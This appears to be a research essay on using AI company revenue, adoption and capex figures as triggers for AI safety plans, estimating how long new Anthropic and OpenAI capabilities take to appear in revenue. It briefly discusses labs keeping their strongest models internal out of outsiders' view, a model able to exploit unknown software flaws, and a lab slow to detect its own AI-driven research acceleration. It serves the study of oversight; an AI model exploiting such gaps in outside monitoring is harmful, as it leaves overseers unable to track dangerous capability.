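# AI revenue, adoption and economic statistics as triggers for changing AI safety strategy

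## Which economic numbers could tell AI safety work to change course?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI from doing large-scale harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. People work on it at universities, non-profit institutes, governments and AI companies. Their plans depend on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which nobody knows. AGI is roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people now do, including the research that produces better AI. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes an industry in which some people think superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, might be here in 2028, while others think it is 15 to 25 years away.

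Plans that suit early automation of AI research are often poor plans if it comes later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three cases, with full automation by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If the date is 2027, detailed plans built on existing techniques are very valuable, and outreach to high-school students is worth little because they would still be in school or college when it mattered. If the date is 2035 or 2045, it makes sense to back candidates for junior political office, who may hold influential posts by then, or to help build a safety research community in China, which would take many years. Forethought also finds that people who can start direct work immediately probably have the most effect if the date is near, whereas funders have more effect if it is somewhat further off, because large sums take time to spend well.

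An organisation or government that doesn't know when something will happen can agree in advance on a trigger, an observation that will change what it does. For example, economist Claudia Sahm's *Direct stimulus payments to individuals* proposed that the US government automatically send people lump-sum payments in a recession. The payments would start when the three-month average of the unemployment rate was at least 0.50 percentage points above its recent low. If the low was 3.5 percent, an average of 4.0 percent would trigger the payments, and Congress would not have to debate whether a recession had begun. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, says in *Economic Downturns* that such triggers can both start and stop a stimulus, and that they avoid the delays of case-by-case decisions. GAO also warns that they are hard to design, partly because it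 is difficult to judge the state of the economy in real time.

Most existing triggers in AI safety depend on what a model can do. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written by Holden Karnofsky, describes the usual form: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. Its worked example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Someone who expects such a model next year and someone who expects it never to arrive can both sign the commitment, since the second person would have to do little beyond some testing. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, lists six capabilities that might deserve such preparation. A more recent example is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called on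 30 November 2026 for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the proposal would require safeguards before each increase in capability.

An economic trigger would apply the same logic to economic data. For example, a foundation might spend most of its budget on training young researchers. Its board could agree today to move half of the budget to work that produces results within a year, once the combined revenue of the leading AI companies passes a stated level. Outsiders could check whether revenue had passed that level without access to any AI model. Whether this would be a good trigger depends on where revenue comes in the sequence of events from investment in AI to a change in the national accounts.

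### The chain from investment to GDP

Economists classify indicators by timing. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators*, leading indicators generally turn before the peaks and troughs of the business cycle, coincident indicators turn with them, and lagging indicators turn afterwards. These labels only make sense relative to some event. For AI safety, the event of interest is the creation of the first model with an important new capability, which happens inside a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

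| Stage | Typical indicator | Timing relative to the new capability |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Capital expenditure (capex): spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips | Before |
| Data centers | Computing capacity that owners have installed and powered | Before |
| Training | Training compute: the amount of calculation that goes into training a model | Before and during |
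| Internal deployment: a lab's own use of a model, often before or without public release | Coding uplift: the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers | Just after, mostly out of public view |
| Public release | Benchmark scores, meaning results on standard tests | After, when the lab chooses |
| Adoption | Share of firms or workers who use AI | After |
| Revenue | Run rate: recent revenue, usually a month's, scaled up to a full year | After |
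| Productivity and GDP | Output per hour worked (labor productivity), output growth that extra labor and capital do not explain (total factor productivity), total output | Last |

Capex can be a leading indicator because a data center has to exist before anyone can train a model in it. The hyperscalers, which are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, order chips and buildings based on what they expect AI to earn. The sums are large enough for outsiders to see. Wiblin put the sector's AI capex for 2026 at perhaps $600 billion. But capex reflects executives' expectations, and many executives can make the same mistake at once.

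Measured productivity necessarily lags behind AI capability. Suppose a new model cuts by a fifth the time needed for tasks that take up 5 percent of all working hours, and one firm in ten has adopted it. The saving is a fifth of a tenth of 5 percent, or 0.1 percent of hours, which nobody could distinguish from the ordinary movement of quarterly statistics, even though the capability already exists in full. The effect becomes visible only after diffusion, the spread of the technology through firms and households, and reorganisation can push measured productivity down before it rises (the productivity J-curve).

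The table simplifies the chain in two ways. First, as Wiblin points out, revenue feeds back into the first stage, because strong sales keep investors willing to pay for chips and let a lab cover more of its own research and training costs. A jump in revenue is therefore a late sign of the current generation of models and, to some degree, an early sign of the computing power behind the next. Second, a lab can use a model for its own research before selling it. A capability may then grow for some time without new customers or sales, and the capex that preceded it may be the only trace in public statistics.

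### Earlier attempts at a list

Tom Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, arranged the data on AI's effects as a waterfall with five levels. At the top are measurements of capability, such as benchmarks built from tasks across the economy. Next come studies of uplift, which measure how much faster people work with AI, followed by adoption, usage (the kinds of task people give the models) and economic effects, such as changes in hiring and wages by occupation. The waterfall leaves out investment and computing power, which come earlier in the chain. It is useful mainly because it separates measures that news reports often conflate. For example, a rise in the number of firms with an AI subscription is evidence of wider adoption, but people in those firms may not be working any faster.

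Cunningham complained that researchers collect all this data with few theories of how each level ought to move. The forecasts he gathered support this. Two academic estimates put AI's effect at 0.06 percent and 1 percent a year, and both in effect assume that AI will not improve. In a model from the research group Epoch AI, gross world product is ten times larger by the time of full automation in 2034. These forecasts differ too much to be used to choose the level of growth that should serve as a trigger. Cunningham himself favours an earlier indicator, the rate at which engineers improve long-running measures of cost and efficiency, such as transistor density, corn yields or data compression. If AI becomes useful for research, those rates should rise before employment changes.

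Steve Newman started from the opposite end. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written in early 2025, he described the slowest and the fastest future he found credible and asked which observations would tell them apart. In the slow one, AI by 2035 is about as embedded in daily life as the smartphone and the general order of things has survived. In the fast one, AGI could come a little after 2028. The signs of the fast path on his list were:

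- reasoning skills that extend beyond mathematics and code to tasks without clear right answers;
- work that does not fit in a chat window, and greater resistance to mistakes and trickery;
- wide adoption of agents, AI systems that pursue a goal semi-independently over many steps;
- real use of AI for longer and longer tasks;
- adoption beyond the enthusiasts who rearrange their work around the tool;
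- larger models that improve on many fronts at once;
- capital spending on data centers that keeps growing geometrically;
- about one breakthrough a year on the scale of the first reasoning models.

Three or four of these are economic. Newman treated capex as a measure of both the resources available and the big companies' confidence. He thought the most important question was how much AI was speeding up AI research, but he doubted that anyone outside the labs could tell. His treatment of adoption is useful for anyone designing a trigger. Rapid adoption supports the fast path, but slow adoption does not rule it out, because regulation and entrenched interests can hold back ordinary firms while AI development continues. He saw slow adoption as a hint that the models themselves are still inflexible only if inertia is the cause.

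A third list, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, covers the far end of the chain. It follows 12 series, several of them taken from tests that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021, and prefers direct measures of economic impact to what it calls leading, speculative ones. On 1 July 2026 it found no decisive evidence of a transformation and rated growth in output, labor productivity and total factor productivity as neutral. Wiblin recounts that by then agents had changed the way many programmers worked. He had also brought his forecast of AGI forward by about a year, partly because revenue had grown so fast. The two judgements are compatible because they draw on different stages of the chain.

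### For and against money as evidence

The argument for economic numbers starts from the weaknesses of benchmarks. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, describes these in an interview summarised in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*. Cotra argues that benchmark tasks are clean and contained while real work is messy, so high scores overstate how much of a job a model can take over. Models also max out the tests, so the tests are poor at tracking progress over time, and the companies decide when to publish a score. Wiblin illustrates the gap between benchmarks and real work with two results from mid-2026. On one set of well-specified professional tasks, AI graders preferred a human's answer to that of the model Claude Fable 5 less than 5 percent of the time. On a newer test that imitates a month of untidy office work, the same model fully completed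 a task only about 3 percent of the time.

Revenue is a harder test of whether AI is useful than a benchmark is. Wiblin argues that it is difficult to persuade people to spend tens of billions of dollars on something they find useless, and for that reason he considers the claim that AI is a mere toy dead. Companies can still make their revenue look better in several ways, and investors' enthusiasm can inflate it, but someone has to spend the money. This seems to me the best argument for economic triggers. However, sales show only that buyers find a model useful, not that it is close to automating research or that it is dangerous.

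The case against using economic numbers as triggers is that they measure AI's effects, while a safety plan has to act on the causes. In Forethought's 2027 scenario, governments and industries other than software have adopted AI only to a limited extent when research becomes fully automated, so a trigger based on broad adoption would fire too late. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) treats the point at which AI agents can do strong research on their own as the natural deadline for having safety measures ready, and a lab could pass that point without selling anything new. Forecasters seem to expect AI to advance rapidly without a matching change in the economy. Cunningham noted in October 2025 that forecasts on Metaculus combined rapid AI progress with fairly flat economic variables, although he added that uncertainty and disagreement among forecasters could also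 produce such smooth averages.

Cotra's position falls between the two. She calls observed productivity the ultimate real-world measure, but she most wants to see the productivity of the AI companies themselves. For instance, she would ask what fraction of a lab's code changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. This is an economic number in that it measures work. It comes from the internal stage of the chain, years before any national statistic could reflect it, but only the labs have it.

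### Four tests for an indicator

Central banks have faced a similar problem with banking crises. In *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, Drehmann and Juselius (2012) argue that an early warning indicator must suit the decision it serves as well as be statistically accurate. Their requirements, with some changes, give four tests for AI indicators.

**How early does the number arrive?** It has to arrive early enough to allow for every delay in responding. In banking, agencies report data late, officials watch a trend for a while before acting, and banks then have a year to meet a higher capital requirement. Drehmann and Juselius therefore want a signal at least one year before a crisis, but no more than five, because a warning that comes too early loses political support while the boom continues. A safety organisation should add up the delays in its own plan. A law may take years, while moving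 researchers to another project may take weeks.

**How well does the indicator track dangerous capability?** An indicator can miss the event or raise a false alarm, and the two mistakes have different consequences. Drehmann and Juselius could test their candidate indicators against 25 banking crises in 27 economies. AGI has no past arrivals to test against, so the link between an economic number and dangerous capability has to rest on reasoning about the steps that connect them. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), the published version of their paper, also found that the ratio of credit to GDP, measured against its trend, worked best far ahead of a crisis, while the burden of debt payments worked best close to one. There is likewise no reason to expect one number to serve every AI safety plan.

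**How easily is the number distorted?** Accounting choices, price cuts, survey wording or a speculative boom can move a number even when the technology hasn't changed. An indicator that crosses its threshold one quarter and drops back the next also leaves people unsure whether to act, which is why Drehmann and Juselius prefer persistent signals.

**How readily do outsiders accept the number?** A foundation can act on its own reading of the evidence, but a legislature needs a number that opponents of the policy also accept. Cotra doubts that confidential reports from labs to a small government agency would be enough, because the agency would struggle to raise a credible alarm over data that nobody else could examine. Outsiders readily accept official output and employment figures, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* starts by acknowledging that timely, trusted measures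 of AI's effects on work and productivity are still lacking.

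## How long after a capability appears does it show up in revenue?

An outsider who watches revenue learns of a new capability after three delays. First, the lab uses the model internally for days or months. Then customers take time to start paying for it, or to pay more. Finally, someone has to publish a revenue figure, because outsiders can't otherwise see a private company's sales. Anthropic's recent models allow fairly good estimates of the total delay, because the company has given dates for both the models and its revenue.

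### Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released its flagship model, Claude Opus 4.5, on 24 November 2025, according to TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). The model was probably finished only about three weeks earlier, since its technical name ends in the date 1 November 2025, although staff may have used earlier versions for longer.

Paying customers could start using Claude Opus 4.5 with little delay or effort. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* announced that the model was available that day in the company's apps, on all three major cloud platforms and through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software call the model. Developers who already used Claude only had to change the model's name in their code. Anthropic also cut the price, and some customers had already tested the model before its release.

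Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and above $30 billion on 6 April 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks these disclosures, lists $14 billion for 12 February (Willison, 2026). Revenue was already growing fast before Opus 4.5, so an outsider would have had to look for a break in the trend. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. At that pace it would have reached about $11.7 billion by 12 February and $16 billion by 6 April. The February figure was a fifth above the old trend, which could easily have been noise. The April figure was almost double the trend, so the break was clear 19 weeks after the release. Adoption accounts for most of that delay, because a run rate reflects recent sales and the April figure was probably only weeks old.

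It is less certain that Opus 4.5 caused the break. You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the time of its release. But *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that its successor, Opus 4.6, was two months old in early April, so some of the growth must have come from the later model. Revenue in any month also comes from a mix of older and newer capabilities. You and Bye expect that if models stopped improving tomorrow, sales would almost certainly keep rising for a while as more customers adopted what already exists. The delay between a model's release and the revenue it brings in therefore varies by customer, from days for one who quickly spends more to two years for one who signs up late.

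Accounts took much longer to appear than figures in press releases. Anthropic filed its prospectus for selling shares to the public, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026, eleven months after Opus 4.5 came out. Anthropic (2026) had submitted a draft to the US regulator on 1 June, but confidentially. Quarterly accounts also lag because they average the strong weeks with the weaker ones before them. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $11.6 billion came in the second quarter. That leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter, or about $19 billion a year, when the run rate at the end of that quarter was around $30 billion.

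### Claude Mythos Preview

For Claude Mythos Preview, the long delay came before any general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, says that staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to make sure it would not damage internal systems. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but did not put it on general sale. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so the company gave access only to a small number of partners for cyber defence.

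Anthropic had announced its $30 billion run rate one day earlier. Almost none of that can have come from sales of the company's strongest model, which its own staff had been using for six weeks.

A public successor, Claude Fable 5, was out by 25 June. Anthropic (2026) describes it as one of two configurations of a new model; the other is Claude Mythos 5. This level of capability therefore took up to four months to go from first internal use to general sale, and some of it never reached the general public. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 does not respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry, and it gives degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Even complete sales figures for Fable 5 would be weak evidence of how much the underlying model helps with AI research, because ordinary customers cannot buy that help at full strength.

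Bloomberg put Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter, the first full quarter with Fable 5 on sale. This was 45 percent more than in the second quarter, when revenue had more than doubled. Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the figure in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* on 28 October, eight months after staff started to use Mythos Preview. His explanations for the slower growth include an impressive new model from OpenAI, concerns about how Anthropic retains Fable users' data, and versions of Opus that people disliked. Someone who relied on revenue would have seen a slowdown after an unusually large jump in capability.

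### GPT-3 and the wait for a usable product

OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. According to You and Bye, GPT-3 was a niche product between those releases, earning at most tens of millions of dollars a year. OpenAI reportedly took in $28 million in 2022, including ChatGPT's first month. Its annualized revenue reached $1 billion in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and then the stronger model GPT-4.

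ChatGPT ran on a later and better model than the original GPT-3, so some of the two and a half years went into research rather than adoption. But most people also couldn't use GPT-3 unless a programmer built something on top of it, whereas ChatGPT let them type to the model directly. Opus 4.5 did not have this problem because it worked in coding tools that already existed, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The 19 weeks are therefore a fair guide for improvements to products that people already buy. A capability that needs a new kind of product, or that customers don't yet know how to use, could still take years to earn much.

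### The arithmetic of delay

A delay matters more when the underlying quantity grows faster. If the quantity doubles every *d* months and the news arrives *L* months late, the quantity has grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) in the meantime. With a doubling time of 5 months and a delay of 12 months, the factor is 2^2.4, or about 5.3.

| Delay | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 12 months |
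|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 8 months | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 10.8 | 5.3 | 2.0 |

The 5-month doubling time comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and refers to coding uplift minus one, meaning the speed-up over working without AI. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, then settled on 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The figure is uncertain because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR believed its numbers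 were too low.

Kokotajlo's other estimates show how far a year's delay could throw off a planner's timeline. He puts current uplift at 2x and expects the Automated Coder to arrive when uplift reaches about 20x. A lab with an Automated Coder would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. To get there, uplift minus one would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A planner who sees today's level a year late will believe that 21 months remain when only nine do. If AI also shortens the doubling time by speeding up research, the error is larger.

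The delays in these cases range from 19 weeks to more than two years, and for Mythos Preview it is hard to say that the capability ever showed up in revenue. A constant delay would do less harm, because planners could correct for it.

### When the best model stays inside the lab

In the full interview published by 80,000 Hours, Cotra worries that a company could get so far ahead that it keeps its strongest systems for internal use and sells products only slightly better than its rivals'. The leading company does this in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of rapid AI progress. The leader's sales would then reflect how good its rivals' products are.

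Warnings matter most when AI takes over AI research. Cotra thinks that progress people had expected to take ten years or more might then take a year or two, or even six months. A signal with Mythos Preview's eight-month delay could arrive after all that progress had happened. Cotra's preferred evidence is productivity inside the labs, but she calls even that "a very late but also very clear signal", and revenue comes later still.

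She doesn't expect labs to volunteer the most useful data, because revealing very fast research progress would invite rivals to copy it and revealing slow progress would disappoint investors. Staff might leak the news, but she doubts that rumours in San Francisco could justify costly decisions in Washington or Brussels. To address the delay, she proposes, among other remedies, that labs publish their best internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they have released the model.

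AI use inside a lab can change quickly. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, up from none in February, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. Revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, so the two measures did not move together. Outsiders could not have seen the change if Anthropic had not chosen to publish the figure, and the company urged other labs to publish theirs.

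The lab itself may be slow to notice a gain, which adds a delay before the other three. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) that Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November to say it had in the past failed to spot large increases in its research speed promptly, and might fail again. The company added that it might soon reach its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration, although no existing model had done so. IT之家 mentions the sceptical reading that a prospectus is partly advertising, but an admission of slow detection seems unlikely to have been included for that purpose.

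Earlier access to internal evidence would also bring false alarms. In the first weeks of internal use, some people at Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Those claims did not hold up on closer inspection, according to the system card, as quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. Anthropic concluded that human research, not AI assistance, explained the model's unusual gains, and that the model did not compress two years of progress into one. It was less confident in the second conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

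### The pressure to sell

The main reply to Cotra is that labs can't afford to keep their best models to themselves. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned about two dollars, but Tully counts $630 billion in future infrastructure contracts, 70 percent of which Anthropic has to pay for even if it doesn't use the capacity. Sales help pay for the next generation of models, so a lab that stops selling falls behind. Competition also pushes labs to release their best models. Anthropic's weak third quarter suggests that customers respond quickly when a rival's product looks better, and Cotra's scenario requires a leader whose rivals are too far behind to matter.

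This argument is convincing over several years but much weaker over several months. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover more than five years of computing at the second quarter's cost of $5.6 billion, although its contracts will raise that cost steeply. A lab can also hold back its best model and earn the revenue it needs from its second-best. Between 6 April and May 2026, Anthropic's run rate rose from $30 billion to $47 billion while Mythos Preview remained off general sale. Anthropic said it withheld the model because of the danger of cyberattacks, and it published a long account of the model, so this was not the secrecy Cotra fears.

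The second part of the reply is that customers now adopt new models faster, which shortens the delay. Some evidence supports this. The number of businesses spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic rose from 500 to 1,000 in less than two months in early 2026. The number spending over $100,000 rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 in the prospectus. Many of the latter may be existing customers who now spend more, but that hardly matters for a revenue signal. Anthropic also published new figures quickly, announcing a run rate roughly every seven or eight weeks between February and May, usually when it raised money. These announcements are voluntary, though, and could stop in the quarter when they would be most informative.

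Nobody has measured the delay consistently across many models, and the difference between GPT-3 and Opus 4.5 mostly reflects that GPT-3 had no product and Opus 4.5 did. The time before general sale seems to have grown instead, from perhaps three weeks for Opus 4.5 to as much as four months for the capabilities of Mythos Preview. Anthropic waited because the model was dangerous. If other labs do the same, the capabilities that safety planners most need to know about will be the slowest to show up in revenue.

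## What does the revenue of AI companies say about how close powerful AI is?

Revenue comes in too late to reveal a particular new model, but it could still show how fast AI is becoming more useful overall. A delay of some months matters less to a planner who only wants to know whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Some forecasters also extend the trend to estimate when revenue will reach a level that only very powerful AI could earn. Their dates depend mainly on which months they use to measure growth and which level of revenue they choose.

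### The record since 2023

Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than the industry's as a whole, because the company started far behind OpenAI and then overtook it. You and Bye, who track these figures for Epoch AI, therefore add the two companies' revenue run rates together.

| Date | Combined run rate | Growth per year until the next date | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | 3.1x | 7.4 months |
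| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 4.7x | 5.4 months |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 7.5x | 4.1 months |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | | |

Technology companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue rarely more than double it in a year, and growth normally slows as a company gets larger. The two labs instead grew faster in each period than in the one before.

The acceleration may have ended by the summer of 2026. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first three months of the year, to about $55 billion at the end of March, and then took about four months to nearly double again. If sustained for a full year, the pace of January to March would have multiplied revenue by 11, and the pace of the next four months would have multiplied it by seven. You and Bye advise against taking such calculations literally, because the dates and amounts in the underlying reports are uncertain.

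Growth has slowed further since then. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus put its run rate at about $81 billion on 31 October. OpenAI's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what it had expected. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal article with anonymous sources, cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). If OpenAI was also near $50 billion at the end of October, the two companies' combined run rate was then about $131 billion, a quarter more than in August. At that pace, revenue would grow about 2.4-fold in a year, compared with 7.5-fold at the pace of the first part of 2026.

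The sum combines two revenue measures that may not be comparable, as Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) cautions. For example, the companies count sales through cloud platforms differently. This affects the size of the sum more than its growth, as long as neither company changes its method.

### How the choice of months changes the answer

In February 2026 Anthropic said its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years, in an announcement collected by Willison. Whether that pace has continued depends on the starting month. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives a run rate of $4 billion for July 2025. Cyprus Mail (2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that it had topped $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Ehsan calculates that it was about $71 billion at the end of September.

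| Period | Anthropic's run rate | Growth if the pace lasted a year |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 to July 2026 | $4 billion to $65 billion | 16x |
| End of 2025 to end of October 2026 | $9 billion to $81 billion | 14x |
| End of 2025 to 6 April 2026 | $9 billion to $30 billion | almost 100x |
| End of July to end of October 2026 | $65 billion to $81 billion | 2.4x |
| End of July to end of September 2026 | $65 billion to $71 billion | 1.7x |
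| October 2026 alone | $71 billion to $81 billion | 4.9x |

With the latest figure at $81 billion, tenfold growth appears to have continued and even sped up if you measure from the end of 2025, but it appears to have collapsed if you measure from the end of July.

The $65 billion for July is the least reliable number in the table. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* pointed out that it came from an unnamed source, and that second-quarter revenue was equivalent to only about $46 billion a year. If the true figure for July was lower, growth since then has been faster than 2.4-fold. But the company's accounts suggest that $65 billion was about right. Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year, which is close to the $68 billion average of a run rate that rose steadily from $65 billion in July to $71 billion in September.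 Ehsan gives no working for the $71 billion, though, and if it was derived from the quarterly accounts, this check is less reassuring.

October's 14 percent jump could be partly noise. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so a few busy weeks can raise the total considerably. The company says that holidays affect the figure and that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that nobody outside the company has verified the underlying data.

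Anthropic's quarterly revenue, which is less sensitive to a few good weeks, also shows a slowdown. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, after growing 144 percent in the second. Quarterly revenue still grew 12-fold over the year to September, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the third quarter was the first on record in which revenue rose by fewer dollars than in the quarter before, about $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion.

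Cape Fear Advisors then projected next year's revenue from the prospectus. Every one of the eight growth rates it measured gave at least $193 billion, but assuming that growth would keep slowing as it did in the third quarter gave about $82 billion. The accounts cover too few quarters to show which projection is more likely.

*Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) calls why growth slowed in the third quarter the biggest open question about the company's finances. Demand for Claude Code and the other products might be close to saturation, or growth might resume. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, partly because some people claim that customers use AI less in the third. The October figures fit that expectation, but they cover only one month.

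OpenAI's two flat months are also hard to interpret. The change was abrupt, since revenue had grown by 50 percent between the second and third quarters. The Wall Street Journal's sources blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2, at least in part, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that customers have not increased their spending. But during one of the flat months, Anthropic added about $10 billion to its run rate, and Google's latest model has been gaining market share. Losing customers to rivals lowers OpenAI's revenue but is not evidence about the limits of AI. Combined revenue, ideally including Google's, is therefore better evidence about the technology than any single lab's.

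### Epoch AI's six years

You and Bye compare the labs' combined revenue run rate, about $100 billion, with world output, which is roughly a thousand times larger. If revenue grows by a factor *g* each year, it takes log *F* / log *g* years to grow by a factor *F*. At threefold annual growth, a thousandfold increase would take 3 / 0.48, or a little over six years.

The paper calls this a very naive calculation, not a reasonable forecast. It is still useful because it shows that revenue can't keep tripling every year for much more than six years unless AI reshapes the economy. That limit depends heavily on the growth rate. Revenue would reach the size of the world economy in about three and a half years at the 7.5-fold annual pace of early 2026, and in about eight years at the 2.4-fold pace since the summer.

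The next few years of revenue growth may be weaker evidence about AI's trajectory than You and Bye suggest. They treat each further year, or even quarter, of very fast growth as important evidence. Two more triplings would take the labs' revenue from $105 billion to $945 billion. But You and Bye also expect that if revenue and benchmark scores both rise briskly until August 2027, and revenue passes $300 billion, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models then stop improving. An ordinary but very successful technology could therefore produce the same revenue as a transformative one for about two more years. Only growth to well beyond $1 trillion would clearly distinguish the two, and by then a planner would have other reasons to notice that AI was transformative. A slowdown at $200 billion would be more informative, because it would count against continued rapid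 growth much sooner.

Whether AI revenue keeps growing depends partly on whether the growth comes from better models or from wider adoption of existing ones. If AI had stopped improving, sales would rise while new customers adopted it and then level off after a few years. If each better generation of models opens up new uses, each can start a new wave of adoption, and total revenue can keep growing. Coding agents may have started one such wave in late 2025. You and Bye leave open how many more will follow, but they suggest two candidates: AI that can undertake large projects, and AI that automates office work outside programming.

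Cape Fear Advisors notes that, in Anthropic's accounts, models released in the six months to September earned over 80 percent of third-quarter revenue. This shows that customers upgrade quickly, but not how much of the revenue depended on progress, because some of those customers would have bought the older models if Anthropic had released nothing new.

The number of large customers is just as ambiguous. Over the year to September, the number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose about 12-fold, almost exactly as much as quarterly revenue. This could be diffusion, with more firms buying the product and each spending about the same, or many of these firms may already have been small customers that passed $100,000 because better models gave them more to do. To separate progress from diffusion, Anthropic would have to publish how spending by the same group of customers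 changes after each release.

### Larsen's argument from revenue to AGI

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, set out a short argument in early 2026 that turns revenue into a date for AGI:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion at the end of 2025. It may keep growing at that rate.
2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will earn between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.
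3. AGI will therefore arrive between the end of 2026, when the trend reaches $100 billion, and the end of 2028, when it reaches $10 trillion.

He uses AGI to mean, roughly, AI whose disappearance would slow AI research more than the disappearance of the human researchers would. Larsen takes the argument seriously without fully accepting it. He suspects that growth will slow, but does not know when. He is more comfortable with the second premise's range, because revenue reflects AI's real-world effects, whereas he finds it very hard to know which benchmark score or amount of computation would correspond to AGI.

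Larsen set the upper limit at $10 trillion because a company with that much revenue would earn around 10 percent of world output. The AI industry as a whole might then earn 50 to 100 percent, which is hard to imagine without AGI. The lower limit has a weaker basis. Larsen chose $100 billion because Anthropic would reach it at the end of 2026 and AGI before then seemed unlikely. The limit therefore rests on his existing view of when AGI will arrive and adds no new evidence about timing. Some critics consider $100 billion far too low, since Walmart earns about $700 billion a year, and they would set the lower limit at $1 trillion. But the delays described earlier suggest that a lab could automate its own research before it sold much of anything, so no level of revenue is low enough to rule out powerful AI.

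Anthropic's run rate has so far stayed above the trend in the first premise. At tenfold growth per year from $10 billion, it would have reached about $68 billion by the end of October, and Anthropic reported $81 billion. But the lead over the trend shrank from 70 percent at the end of July to about 20 percent three months later. The next table starts from $81 billion and shows when Anthropic would reach three levels within Larsen's range.

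| Growth per year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 6x | December 2026 | March 2028 | July 2029 |
| 2.4x | January 2027 | September 2029 | May 2032 |

Slower growth makes the forecast later and less precise. The range spans a factor of 100, which takes two years to cover at tenfold annual growth and more than five years at 2.4-fold annual growth. A planner who accepts Larsen's second premise but uses the growth rate since July would conclude that AGI could arrive at almost any time between early 2027 and 2032. That forecast is little help in choosing between a plan suited to 2027 and one suited to 2032.

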